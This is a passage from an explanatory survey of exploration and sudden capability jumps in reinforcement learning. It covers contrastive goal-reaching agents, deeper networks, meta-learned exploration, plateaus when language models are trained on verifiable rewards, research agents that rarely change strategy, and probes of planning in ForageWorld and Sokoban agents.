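The untrained networks represent all states in nearly the same way, so every state resembles the goal. Training then changes the representations of the states the agent visits. In this version of the method, every representation has length 1. Suppose the representation of each visited state has a shared part of length 0.9 in the goal's direction, and an individual part at right angles to the goal and to the other individual parts. The inner product of two different states is then 0.9² = 0.81, close to the value of 1 for a state with itself, so the states are hard to tell apart.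 Without the shared part, it would be 0. Contrastive training rewards telling the states apart, so it shrinks the shared part, and the visited states lose their similarity to the goal.

Unvisited states still score as similar to the goal, so the agent moves on to them. Suppose familiar rooms in one direction have a similarity of 0.1 and unvisited rooms in another have 0.8. A softmax policy that divides these scores by 0.2 picks the unvisited rooms 97% of the time. Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal becomes a correct match for the states on the way there. Their similarity to the goal rises, and the agent starts to repeat the route.

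The optimistic agent in Deep Sea worked in much the same way. A contrastive agent therefore has something like a novelty bonus, but the bonus comes from the goal-reaching objective itself and has no weight β to tune.

Bastankhah and colleagues prove that similarity falls to zero under three simplifying assumptions: the goal's representation stays fixed, the explored region doesn't contain the goal, and the representations start as a shared part plus independent noise. They don't prove that a successful route ends up fully similar to the goal, but it did become more similar in their experiments.

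### Editing the representation

Bastankhah and colleagues tested whether the effect needs a neural network by replacing the network with a table. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The table held a separate list of 16 numbers for each arrangement of the disks, and the agent knew the result of every move. Before the agent solved the puzzle, the lists for the arrangements it visited most became the least similar to the goal's list, and afterwards this relationship reversed.

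When they instead stored a separate similarity for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience and ended with a low success rate. This is probably because a state's similarity to an unvisited goal then has its own entry, which training never updates. When each state is represented by a list of numbers, training that distinguishes visited states from one another also changes their similarity to the goal.

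In other experiments, the researchers changed the representation directly in a four-room maze. When they gave a small patch the same representation as the goal, the agent visited it far more often and made detours to it even on successful trips. When they gave one room the opposite of the goal's representation, the agent avoided it and found another way round. They also moved the agent's starting position closer to the goal during training, but it still headed for the nearest area that resembled the goal, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. These interventions are stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed only the supposed cause, and the agent's behaviour changed as a result.

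The study also compared the contrastive agent with PPO plus the RND novelty bonus in a four-room maze. After 300,000 steps, the contrastive agent succeeded 98% of the time and the RND agent 90%. The researchers then added a coordinate that changed at random in one room. This noise kept producing observations that were new to the RND agent, which visited 91% of the enlarged set of states, compared with 36% for the contrastive agent. Success fell by similar amounts, about 11% for the RND agent and 8% for the contrastive agent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, because the contrastive agent also reuses old experience and PPO doesn't.

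### Where the effect fails

Exploration depended on how the agent collected its data and on the form of the score. When Bastankhah and colleagues gave the agent a new random goal in each episode, the similarity of familiar areas to the goal didn't fall to zero, and the agent often got trapped in small regions that still looked slightly more like the goal than their surroundings. Exploration was no longer effective when Liu and colleagues replaced the score's inner product with a single network that took the state, action and goal together.

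The agent also needs to start out optimistic. In one test, the researchers gave two small patches an initial representation unlike the goal's, and the agent avoided them. If the only route led through such a patch, the agent might never find the goal.

Exploration eventually stops if the agent can't reach the goal. In the version without a neural network, the agent explored the whole maze until every state had lost its similarity to the goal, then wandered at random. With neural networks, Liu and colleagues found that an agent with an impossible goal got stuck and left a fair number of states unexplored.

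Episodes that end in failure cause another problem. If an action kills the agent half the time, the fatal attempts leave no later states to record, so the action looks safer than it is. *Arrive and Survive (2026)* corrects this bias by estimating how much of the future each action cuts off. The corrected method still has the exploration limits of contrastive learning, and it can cover the possible goals unevenly in difficult tasks.

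All these results concern tasks where someone can show the agent what success looks like. A game played for a high score may have no state that represents success. Bastankhah and colleagues leave general reward maximisation to later work and give no guarantee of how much experience the method needs.

### New behaviour at greater depth

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, found jumps of a different kind. They trained contrastive agents with networks of different depths, meaning different numbers of layers. Most reinforcement learning uses two to five layers, while theirs had from 4 to 1,024. Their agents trained on a range of goals. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal:

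| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushes an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 61 | 441 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze that first leads away from the goal | 11 | 286 |
| Humanoid on open ground | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |

Performance often jumped at a particular network depth instead of rising evenly, at 8 layers for the four-legged robot in the large maze and at 64 for the humanoid in the U-shaped maze. On open ground, a humanoid with 4 layers fell or threw itself towards the goal, and one with 16 walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, agents with 64 layers still often collapsed at the wall, while some with 256 learned to vault over it.

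Each depth is a separate agent trained from scratch, so the shift from falling to walking is a difference between agents, not a change in one agent during training. The main comparison also doubled the depth each time, from 4 to 8, 16, 32 and 64 layers, so a change between the last two depths could be spread over 32 layers.

In the maze that first leads away from the goal, the 4-layer network gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, even when a wall blocked the way. The 64-layer network's scores followed the path through the maze. A shallow network may therefore cause an agent to get stuck by creating a dead end like those in Lehman and Stanley's mazes.

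Wang and colleagues separated exploration from learning by having one network collect all the data while a deep network and a shallow one learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. Depth therefore helped the agent find useful experience as well as learn from it, but a deep network couldn't make up for poor data.

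SAC and two other common methods gained nothing from networks deeper than 4 layers. When contrastive agents learned from a fixed set of recorded data, performance fell sharply with depth in two of three tasks. Training the humanoid on open ground took 1.5 hours with 4 layers and 11 hours with 64.

### A trial pull that pays for itself

An agent can also learn to explore as part of its strategy. Suppose each episode consists of ten pulls, which the agent can divide between two slot machines. The left one always pays 0.6. The right one pays 1 on every pull in half of all episodes and 0 on every pull in the other half, and the agent isn't told which kind of episode it is in.

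A single pull on the right-hand machine is worth 0.5 on average, 0.1 less than the safe choice. An agent that always plays safe earns 6 per episode. One that tries the right-hand machine first and then acts on the result earns 10 in the good episodes and 0 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 in the bad ones, or 7.7 on average. The trial pull loses an average of 0.1 at once but adds 1.8 over the next nine pulls. It would lower average earnings in an episode of one pull, but it raises them in any longer episode.

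An agent without a memory can't use the result of the trial, so the best it can do is play safe for a return of 6. If the agent has a memory, ordinary training on the total return favours exploration without a bonus. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. Reinforcement learning changes the network's parameters slowly over many episodes, while only the contents of the memory change within an episode.

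But the agent may take a long time to learn this strategy. Let x be the probability of a trial pull, y the probability of staying with the right machine after a payment of 1, and z the probability of staying after a payment of 0. If the agent makes that second choice once for all nine remaining pulls, and plays safe throughout when it skips the trial, the expected return is

J = 6 + x·(−0.1 + 1.8y − 2.7z)

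When every probability is 0.5, the derivative with respect to x is −0.55, so training at first discourages the trial pull, just as it discouraged the first step down the corridor. The agent learns the right response to each payment only in episodes where it makes the trial pull, so this learning slows as x falls. If each probability is parameterized by a sigmoid and the gradients are exact, x drops only to about 0.46 before it recovers. If the agent started with a strong preference for the safe machine, x would take much longer to recover.

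### AdA

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) applied this kind of training on a very large scale to AdA, DeepMind's agent for simulated 3D tasks. In each test, AdA gets several trials at an unfamiliar task, and the researchers record its score on the last one, so AdA can use the earlier trials to find out how the task works.

AdA scored higher with more trials on over 80% of the test tasks. The researchers also wrote 30 new tasks by hand and tested both AdA and human players on them. Median scores rose with more trials for both AdA and the humans. On most of these tasks, AdA improved at least as steeply as the humans, especially over the first few trials.

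These figures show fast adaptation, but they don't measure exploration separately. A score can rise because the agent tested something and remembered the result, or because it repeated a mostly correct plan more accurately. The median also doesn't show which tasks AdA failed to improve on.

Such an improvement can be abrupt without being a strategy shift in training. In the slot machine example, a trained agent may change machines after a single payment of 0, but its policy stays the same because it already specified what to do for either outcome. The same distinction applies to language agents, which can also adapt within an episode.

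### What partial observability already requires

Critics object that this is unsurprising. The environment is partially observable, so the agent can't see everything that matters, such as which kind of episode it is in. Its past observations contain that information, so the best policy has to depend on them. Reinforcement learning is supposed to find good policies, and in the slot machine example the good policy begins with a trial. On this view, saying that a learning algorithm has "emerged" only means that the agent takes its observations into account.

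The objection is right that the calculation in the example already shows that the best policy explores, so anyone could have predicted this without training a network. It is also right that behaviour alone doesn't reveal how a network works inside. An agent might have learned a general way to investigate new tasks, or it might only recognise which of several familiar tasks it faces and recall the right response. Recognition is enough in the example because there are only two kinds of episode.

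But the best policy may be hard to find. In the slot machine example, the derivative is negative at the start, which shows that training can discourage exploration even when the best policy requires it. AdA's results are evidence that training can overcome this in a large and varied set of tasks. They also show improvement on tasks that people wrote separately for the test. That improvement doesn't follow from the objection, since a policy can be nearly perfect on its training tasks and fail on others.

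A better test of learned exploration would use tasks that require a kind of exploration the agent didn't need in training. In the slot machine task, for example, the right machine might pay 0 on the first pull and 1 on every later pull. An agent that had only learned to leave a machine after a 0 would miss the later rewards, while a more general explorer might try the machine again, at least in a long episode.

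Learned exploration also depends on ordinary exploration during training. If every training task were a corridor requiring forty decisions, the agent would almost never have a success in memory to build on. It could learn to explore such corridors only if training also included shorter ones.

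## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning make the same jumps?

Language models can face the same difficulty as an agent in a long corridor. A model that writes a proof or a program may have to get dozens of steps right before it earns any reward. Even so, some models have earned almost no reward for hundreds of updates and then quickly learned to solve most problems of the same kind.

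The model is the policy. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The model's earlier training on text can leave the right answer with a tiny probability.

### Learning from checked answers

In "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", a program checks each finished answer. It compares the model's answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. The usual reward is 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for anything else, so the model gets no feedback on individual steps.

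A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same problem and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

where rᵢ is its reward. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one answer in a group of sixteen is right, its advantage is about 3.9, and each wrong answer gets about −0.26. If all sixteen are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the group contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all sixteen are right.

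If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, about 1.6% of its groups contain a success. If it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, 0.016% do. The learning curve looks flat in both cases, so you can't tell from it whether the model can't solve the problem or just solves it very rarely. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success more weight, but in the earlier problem with two actions, the wait would still be roughly inversely proportional to the starting probability.

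### From no solutions to nearly all

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) created several families of programming problems to test whether reinforcement learning can get a model past such a plateau. The clearest result comes from problems based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a small programming language for describing factories and wrote new puzzles, so that no model could have seen the solutions.

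Ordinary programming habits are of little use in this language, which has two main kinds of machine. A "puller" removes a colour from the front of the tape and sends the robot along a route that depends on the colour. A "painter" adds a colour to the end. In a blog post, Sun and colleagues compare this system to a Turing machine (the standard theoretical model of a computer) that can read only at the left end of its tape and write only at the right.

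In the puzzle family called HAS, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Training used 742 other puzzles. For each update, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles, or 768 programs per update.

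GRPO with the all-or-nothing reward made no progress. When Sun and colleagues instead rewarded the fraction of tests that a program passed, the model improved for about 100 updates and then levelled off, but it still almost never passed every test. They succeeded by warming up with the fractional reward and then switching to the all-or-nothing one. For about 450 updates, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles it attempted. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and it ended up solving nearly all of them.

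The warm-up probably helped by making complete solutions frequent enough to learn from. With batches of 768 programs and a success rate of one in a million, there would be a success about once every 1,300 updates. At a rate of one in a thousand, about half of the batches would contain a success.

The all-or-nothing measure may also make the rise look more abrupt than the learning behind it. Suppose a puzzle had twenty independent tests. A model with an 80% chance of passing each test would pass all of them about 1% of the time, while one with a 98% chance would do so 67% of the time. Real tests of the same program aren't independent, so the effect is probably smaller.

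Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term from supervised learning for when a network memorises its training examples and only much later succeeds on new ones. But the model here fails even on its training puzzles until the jump, so its plateau is more like those in earlier sections.

Some changes to training made the jump happen earlier. One was to save successful programs and add up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again, but after the jump the model improved more slowly than with standard training. Another was to show the model which tests it had failed and let it continue, but this made training less stable, and the model sometimes repeated its wrong solution.

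Practice on easier puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only certain kinds of puzzle worked. After training on some basic puzzles, one version of the model practised recognising repeated colour patterns, and another practised treating the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. The two kinds of puzzle were about equally difficult. The first version went on to master HAS, which also involves finding patterns, while the second version's success rate stayed low.

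The warm-up also failed on a harder family called PREPEND, where the model passed somewhat more tests but never all of them. The plateau and jump did appear when a different model, Nemotron-14B, was trained on HAS, and when the original model was trained on the pattern puzzles. On the puzzles, performance collapsed when training continued after the model had learned the task.

### How far the skill transfers

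Sun and colleagues tested transfer with a different task, in which the model writes a program to predict where a bouncing object will be at a given time. They trained the model on six kinds of scene, with features such as rotating containers or gravity, using 1,000 basic problems of each kind. The starting model could already solve some of these problems, so they used the all-or-nothing reward from the beginning. The success rate stayed close to zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70% around update 200.

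They then tested the trained model on new problems:

| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy (one level harder than basic) | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | under 10% |
| Two familiar features combined | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions that produce periodic motion | near 0% |

Before training, the model solved almost none of the combined problems. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining features is relatively easy in code because a program can merge the parts that handle each feature. The periodic problems require a different kind of solution, which the model did not find.

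### New abilities or latent ones?

Reinforcement learning could improve a model's score by making its good answers more frequent, without teaching it to solve anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

The choice of k can determine whether training appears to help. For example, suppose a model solves problem A in half of its attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A 95% of the time and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, but its pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

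Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, average success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

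With so many attempts, a model might guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 school maths problems and 5 of 6 competition problems. These samples are small, but the programming results showed the same pattern, and a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

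They also measured, on only two problems, how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and found that those answers resembled ones the base model was likely to write. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, instead raised success at every k, which suggests that the model had learned to solve additional problems.

The two studies are largely compatible because they measured different things. Yue and colleagues compared models that had mostly been trained on ordinary collections of problems, with a reward for correct answers. The base models could already solve many of those problems given enough attempts. Sun and colleagues chose one family of puzzles that their model had never solved, and added a reward for partial success. Their result contradicts the stronger claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond what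 its base version can do. But it doesn't show that rewarding only correct final answers is enough, since that failed on HAS.

They also leave open what counts as a new ability. With 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, the starting model failed 12,800 times, which is still compatible with an average success rate of about one in 4,000. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually form a correct answer. A random agent would also eventually get through the forty-decision corridor, but it would be odd to call that an ability. Whether an ability is new therefore depends on how many attempts one allows, and the practical question is whether training makes a solution available that would take too many attempts to find by sampling.

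### Easy problems that prepare the way for hard ones

Real training sets mix easy and hard problems. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen et al., 2026) explains mathematically how this mixture can produce either steady progress or long plateaus.

In their model, a problem consists of a starting state and L operations to apply in order. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, already knows how to carry out each operation. It still has to learn where in the prompt to find the next one, and it receives a reward only if the final state is right. Let Δ be the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated one. If the number of possible states is large and certain other errors are rare, then

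expected reward ≈ Δ^L

and the gradient that improves the search for the next operation is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

The first factor is tiny when the model makes too many mistakes to finish a long problem. The second shrinks when the model has almost nothing left to learn. The table compares problems of 5 and 45 steps, assuming for simplicity that Δ is the same for both:

| Δ | Reward, 5 steps | Reward, 45 steps | Gradient, 5 steps | Gradient, 45 steps |
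|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | almost 0 | 0.016 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.009 | 0.059 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.0095 | 0.0064 |

At first, nearly all the gradient comes from the short problems. Success at both lengths depends on the same parameters, so training on short problems also raises Δ for long ones. When Δ goes from 0.9 to 0.99, success on the long problems jumps from under 1% to 64%. Reddy's model of the maze has the same kind of hidden progress.

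In the actual model, Δ is lower for longer problems because the network has more operations to choose between. If the next length is much greater, the model must solve the short problems almost perfectly before the long ones provide a useful gradient. By then, 1 − Δ is tiny for the short problems, so they also provide little gradient, and learning slows to a plateau. If the next length is only moderately greater, the longer problems start to provide a useful gradient while the shorter ones still do. Huang and colleagues call this an "implicit curriculum" because the model progresses from easy to hard problems without anyone setting that order.

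They estimate how long the plateau lasts, up to logarithmic factors and a common multiplier. Let d be the number of possible states and C a constant that depends on how well the network has learned the single operations. With large jumps in length, the plateau grows as d^(C−1). If each length is R times the previous one, for a moderate R, it grows at most as

d^((1 − C/(C+R))·C − 1)

For C = 4 and R = 4, these come to d³ and d. Smaller gaps add levels to pass through, but the total time is still shorter. The formulas describe how training time grows with d, so they don't predict the number of updates in a real run.

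Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to multiply whole numbers. When both factors had three digits, or both had four, it reached over 90% accuracy within 100 updates. With five-digit factors, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates. When the training mixture included every length from three to nine digits, accuracy on each length improved soon after accuracy on the one before it. When the mixture contained only three, six and nine digits, accuracy on the six-digit problems went through a long plateau, and accuracy on the nine-digit problems stayed at zero.

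These results fit the theory, but the failure at nine digits shows only the plateau, not the later jump the theory predicts. In a similar comparison with a larger model, the mixture with bigger gaps also contained harder problems (up to 18 digits instead of 10), so gap size wasn't the only difference.

In the theory, problems differ only in length. Hard problems can also require skills that easy ones don't teach, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. For example, Sun and colleagues' number puzzles didn't prepare the model for HAS.

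### When the answers stop varying

Training can also stall because the model's answers become too similar. As training reinforces successful answers, the policy's entropy falls, and more groups contribute nothing to learning because their answers are all right or all wrong. Yue and colleagues tested whether this loss of variety explains why trained models solve fewer problems than their base models at large k. Making a trained model's answers as random as the base model's helped slightly but didn't close the gap.

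Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalize the Temperature*, tried to restore the variety of a model's outputs after one stage of reinforcement learning and before the next. They first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths until its average entropy per token fell below 0.08. A choice between two tokens has about this entropy when one has a probability of 98.5% and the other 1.5%.

They then trained the model, on text that it wrote itself, to match a flatter version of its own token distribution. They flattened the distribution by dividing the scores of all possible tokens by a "temperature" of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens somewhat more likely. In the two-token example, this would raise the 1.5% to about 3%. Because the target distribution came from the current version of the model, each update flattened the model's distribution further.

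The entropy rose slowly at first, then jumped around the ninth or tenth update, while accuracy on two benchmarks stayed about the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that some unlikely lines of reasoning had become probable enough for the model to start writing them, and that these unusual beginnings led to unfamiliar text, where its predictions of the next token were less certain. On average, a randomly sampled answer first differed from the model's most likely answer after about 57 tokens before the jump and about 50 afterwards. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

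The jump happened in a separate stage with no task reward, so it wasn't a strategy shift during reinforcement learning. It changed the variety of the answers without making them better. Its benefit appeared when reinforcement learning resumed. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks reached 36.6%, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training and 35.9% when the researchers only raised the temperature used to sample answers during training. These differences are small, and Yang and colleagues tested the whole procedure on only two sizes of one model family.

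### Agents that keep to their first plan

After training, a model's parameters no longer change, but it can still explore during a task by trying something, reading the result and choosing a different approach. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* that agents rarely did this in a long research task.

The task was to improve a small language model by training it further, with ten hours on one processor. Lim and colleagues analysed 1,338 runs by three agent systems. They defined a strategy as the combination of training method, data source and sequence of training stages. Changes to settings or data formatting, and repairs to faulty code, counted as execution. An agent's final shortfall then has two parts:

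total gap = (best possible score − best score with this strategy) + (best score with this strategy − score achieved)

Better execution can reduce only the second part. An agent that perfects a poor strategy is much like a policy at a local optimum.

The agents usually chose a strategy before they had any results, and the choice depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly started by retraining all the model's parameters on examples, while OpenAI's Codex CLI mostly adjusted only a small set of parameters. The agents changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, or 2.1%. Keeping the first strategy is reasonable if it works well, but changes were also uncommon on a set of competition maths problems where final scores stayed close to zero.

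In further experiments to find out what Claude Code lacked, Lim and colleagues first gave it a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that evaluated its results. With this help, it closed 75% of the gap in score between the untrained model and the developer's own trained version, compared with 49% without it. But it followed all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. In one case it wrote a program for reinforcement learning, as the evaluator had suggested, but never ran it.

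Given more computation, the agent mostly kept refining the same strategy. When a person reviewed the plan before training, the agent started with a different strategy but then kept to it. A single instruction to switch strategies during the run worked better. The researchers continued the run from the same point with and without the instruction, with the same time remaining, and the instruction improved the final score on all three tasks, by up to 17.44 points.

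They conclude that the agent could have carried out another strategy but did not decide to abandon its own. The experiment shows that the agent could carry out a new strategy, but the person who gave the instruction also judged when to switch and what to try. Telling the agent to switch to a randomly chosen strategy would separate the benefit of switching from the benefit of good advice. In Intelligent Go-Explore, by comparison, the program repeatedly prompts the model to choose which earlier state to return to, so reconsidering is part of the procedure.

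The tendency may also depend on the model and the software around it. *AutoTrainess* (2026) describes agents running GPT-5.4 that first learned how the benchmark worked and later tried a wider range of training methods. But they still continued from their best model so far 322 times and restarted from the original model only 133 times. The study didn't measure strategy changes the same way Lim and colleagues did, so it doesn't settle how common the problem is.

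### Training a model to explore

Reinforcement learning can also reward a language agent for using early attempts to improve later ones, as it did for AdA. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) does this with a method called LaMer, which trains the agent over several attempts at the same task. The paper applies LaMer to two puzzle games, Sokoban and MineSweeper, and to an online shopping task called Webshop.

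LaMer had a higher success rate within three attempts than prompting methods and ordinary reinforcement learning in all three environments. In MineSweeper and Webshop, it did slightly worse than the best ordinary reinforcement learning method on the first attempt and overtook it by the second or third. An agent that used its first attempt to gather information would be expected to show this pattern. But LaMer's attempts were also more varied, which by itself raises the chance that one of three succeeds. To separate the two effects, one could erase the agent's memory between attempts and see how much of the advantage remains.

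ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration more directly, in small games whose rules the player has to discover. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that people could solve every game, but the best score among leading models at the March release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation later measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and, with its standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. These scores compare different models rather than stages of one training run, so they don't show whether any of the models learned gradually or in jumps.

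The harness also affects scores. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) studies models that rewrite this software themselves. In 27 series of revisions, the models often changed how the harness worked, such as how much it remembered or how often it consulted the model. In one successful case, three practice games had hit the harness's self-imposed limit of 100 decisions, and the model used this feedback to write a much better version. But neither large revisions nor changes of strategy reliably improved performance on new games.

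## What does a jump show about the agent's model of its environment?

The seekers in hide-and-seek took about 75 million episodes to start climbing ramps into the hiders' shelters. Someone who compared recordings from before and after might conclude that the seekers had suddenly understood what a ramp does. The recordings can't show that, because at least three different changes inside an agent could produce the same behaviour:

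- New knowledge: the network starts to represent something it didn't represent before, such as the fact that a ramp makes it possible to get over a wall.
- Newly used knowledge: the network already represented this fact, but the agent's choices didn't depend on it, perhaps because getting over walls earned nothing.
- A habit: the agent learns to push a ramp to a closed shelter and walk up it, and nothing in the network predicts the result.

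An agent needs a world model for any behavior that isn't a habit. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Here the term has the narrower meaning of a representation that predicts the consequences of actions. An estimate of future reward isn't a world model on its own, because it predicts how much reward will come but not what will happen.

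In the best-known example of newly used knowledge, the psychologists Tolman and Honzik (1930) let rats wander for ten days through a maze with no food in it, then put food at the end. Within a day or two, these rats made as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there from the start. They had learned the layout before their errors suddenly fell. Artificial agents can also learn a layout without a reward. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) examined transformers that had learned to solve new mazes from the experience in their input. The transformers' internal activity reflected the structure of each maze, although no training objective required this, and in a grid maze the pattern was much the same with or without a reward.

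Knowledge can also build up gradually before it affects behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how this happens in grokking, where a network develops a general solution while memorised answers still dominate its output. Performance on new examples jumps when the general solution begins to dominate instead.

### Three tests

Researchers can test these explanations in three ways. They can try to decode the relevant fact from the network's activity before and after the shift, alter that activity and watch what the agent does, or change the environment after training. In the ramp example, they would expect these results:

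| Test | New knowledge | Newly used knowledge | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode the ramp's effect before the shift | fails | works | fails |
| Decode it after the shift | works | works | fails |
| Make the network represent the ramp as useless | agent tries something else | agent tries something else | nothing to alter |
| Make the walls visibly too high for the ramp | agent stops using ramps | agent stops using ramps | agent keeps using ramps until it is retrained |

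Only decoding from before the shift separates new knowledge from newly used knowledge, so researchers need saved copies of the network from that period.

Each test can also mislead. Decoding usually relies on a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activity. A probe may detect information that the agent never uses, or compute the answer itself from the agent's observations. If it detects nothing, the network may still encode the information in a form that the probe can't pick up. And an agent that has trained with walls of many heights may pass the last test by using a separate learned response for each height.

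### A sudden change in ForageWorld

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose behaviour did change abruptly. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 × 96 cells with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid. The agent sees only the 9 × 11 cells around it, and every episode takes place in a new arena. Its reward at each step depends on whether its health, food, water and energy are above half their maximum. The agent has a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next that can serve as memory. The researchers trained this network with PPO, without an explicit world model.

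Early in training, the agents stayed near their starting point for long periods. After about 20,000 rounds, they travelled further, balanced food and water better, and made tools much more often. Each round uses 65,536 steps, so these changes came together after about 1.3 billion of the 3 billion steps.

The timing is uncertain for two reasons. The researchers recorded behaviour only every 134 million steps, so the transition could have taken far fewer steps than that. The baseline settings also schedule pruning, which removes weak connections from the network, for round 20,000. Pruned and unpruned agents performed about equally well, but pruning might still have influenced when the behaviour changed.

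Trained agents explored each new arena in widening loops, then began travelling directly between food patches they had found. This change happened within an episode, so it came from memory, not further training. The agents preferred patches they had visited recently, where they had seen many cows and met few predators. Agents without a recurrent network got trapped in small loops and died much sooner.

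Simmons-Edler and colleagues then trained a linear decoder on the recurrent network's activity. The decoder could estimate the agent's position relative to its starting point up to 50–100 steps into the past and the future, more accurately than a baseline derived from average movement. They interpret this as evidence of memory and planning.

The evidence for memory is stronger than the evidence for planning. An agent's current position limits where it can be 50 steps later, so a decoder may predict its future position fairly well even if the agent has no plan. The researchers also didn't alter the activity to see whether the agent would go somewhere else. In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) acknowledge that behaviour can't show whether an agent is planning either. An agent walking towards food might have planned its route, but it might also be deciding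 step by step from memory or following a simple rule.

The map of positions also didn't come from the survival reward alone. The researchers also trained the agents to report their position relative to the start. When they removed this second objective, decoding accuracy fell to chance. The agents then did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, so they could survive in a small arena without a position signal that the decoder could detect.

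### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies all three kinds of test to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent trained for 250 million steps without an explicit world model. Its recurrent network has three layers, each laid out like the board, and performs three rounds of computation before every move.

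The researchers looked for two predictions about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". A linear probe given only the 32 numbers stored for a square predicted these events far better than a probe given the raw board. When drawn together on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

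The researchers made the agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it fifteen more rounds of computation. The decoded plans became more accurate over those rounds. In some examples, the network first represented a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one.

To find out whether the agent acted on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one. The agent normally took the short route. They then altered the network's activity to represent the short route as one the agent would never use, and the first move of the long route as one it would make. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, compared with alterations of similar size in random directions:

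| Layer altered | Agent's own route | Random control | Route of a box | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers also changed the environment, for example by adding boxes or making walls appear and disappear during a level. The agent's plans adapted in the examples they present, but these examples don't show how often the agent adapts successfully.

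These results are hard to explain as a simple habit, since the network represents moves many steps ahead and changing that representation changes the route. The probes reveal what the agent is going to do and where the boxes will go as a result, but they don't show a complete world model, which would also cover what would happen after other actions. The network's layout also matches Sokoban's grid, which may make planning unusually easy to learn. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a second game and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

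### What a diamond is worth

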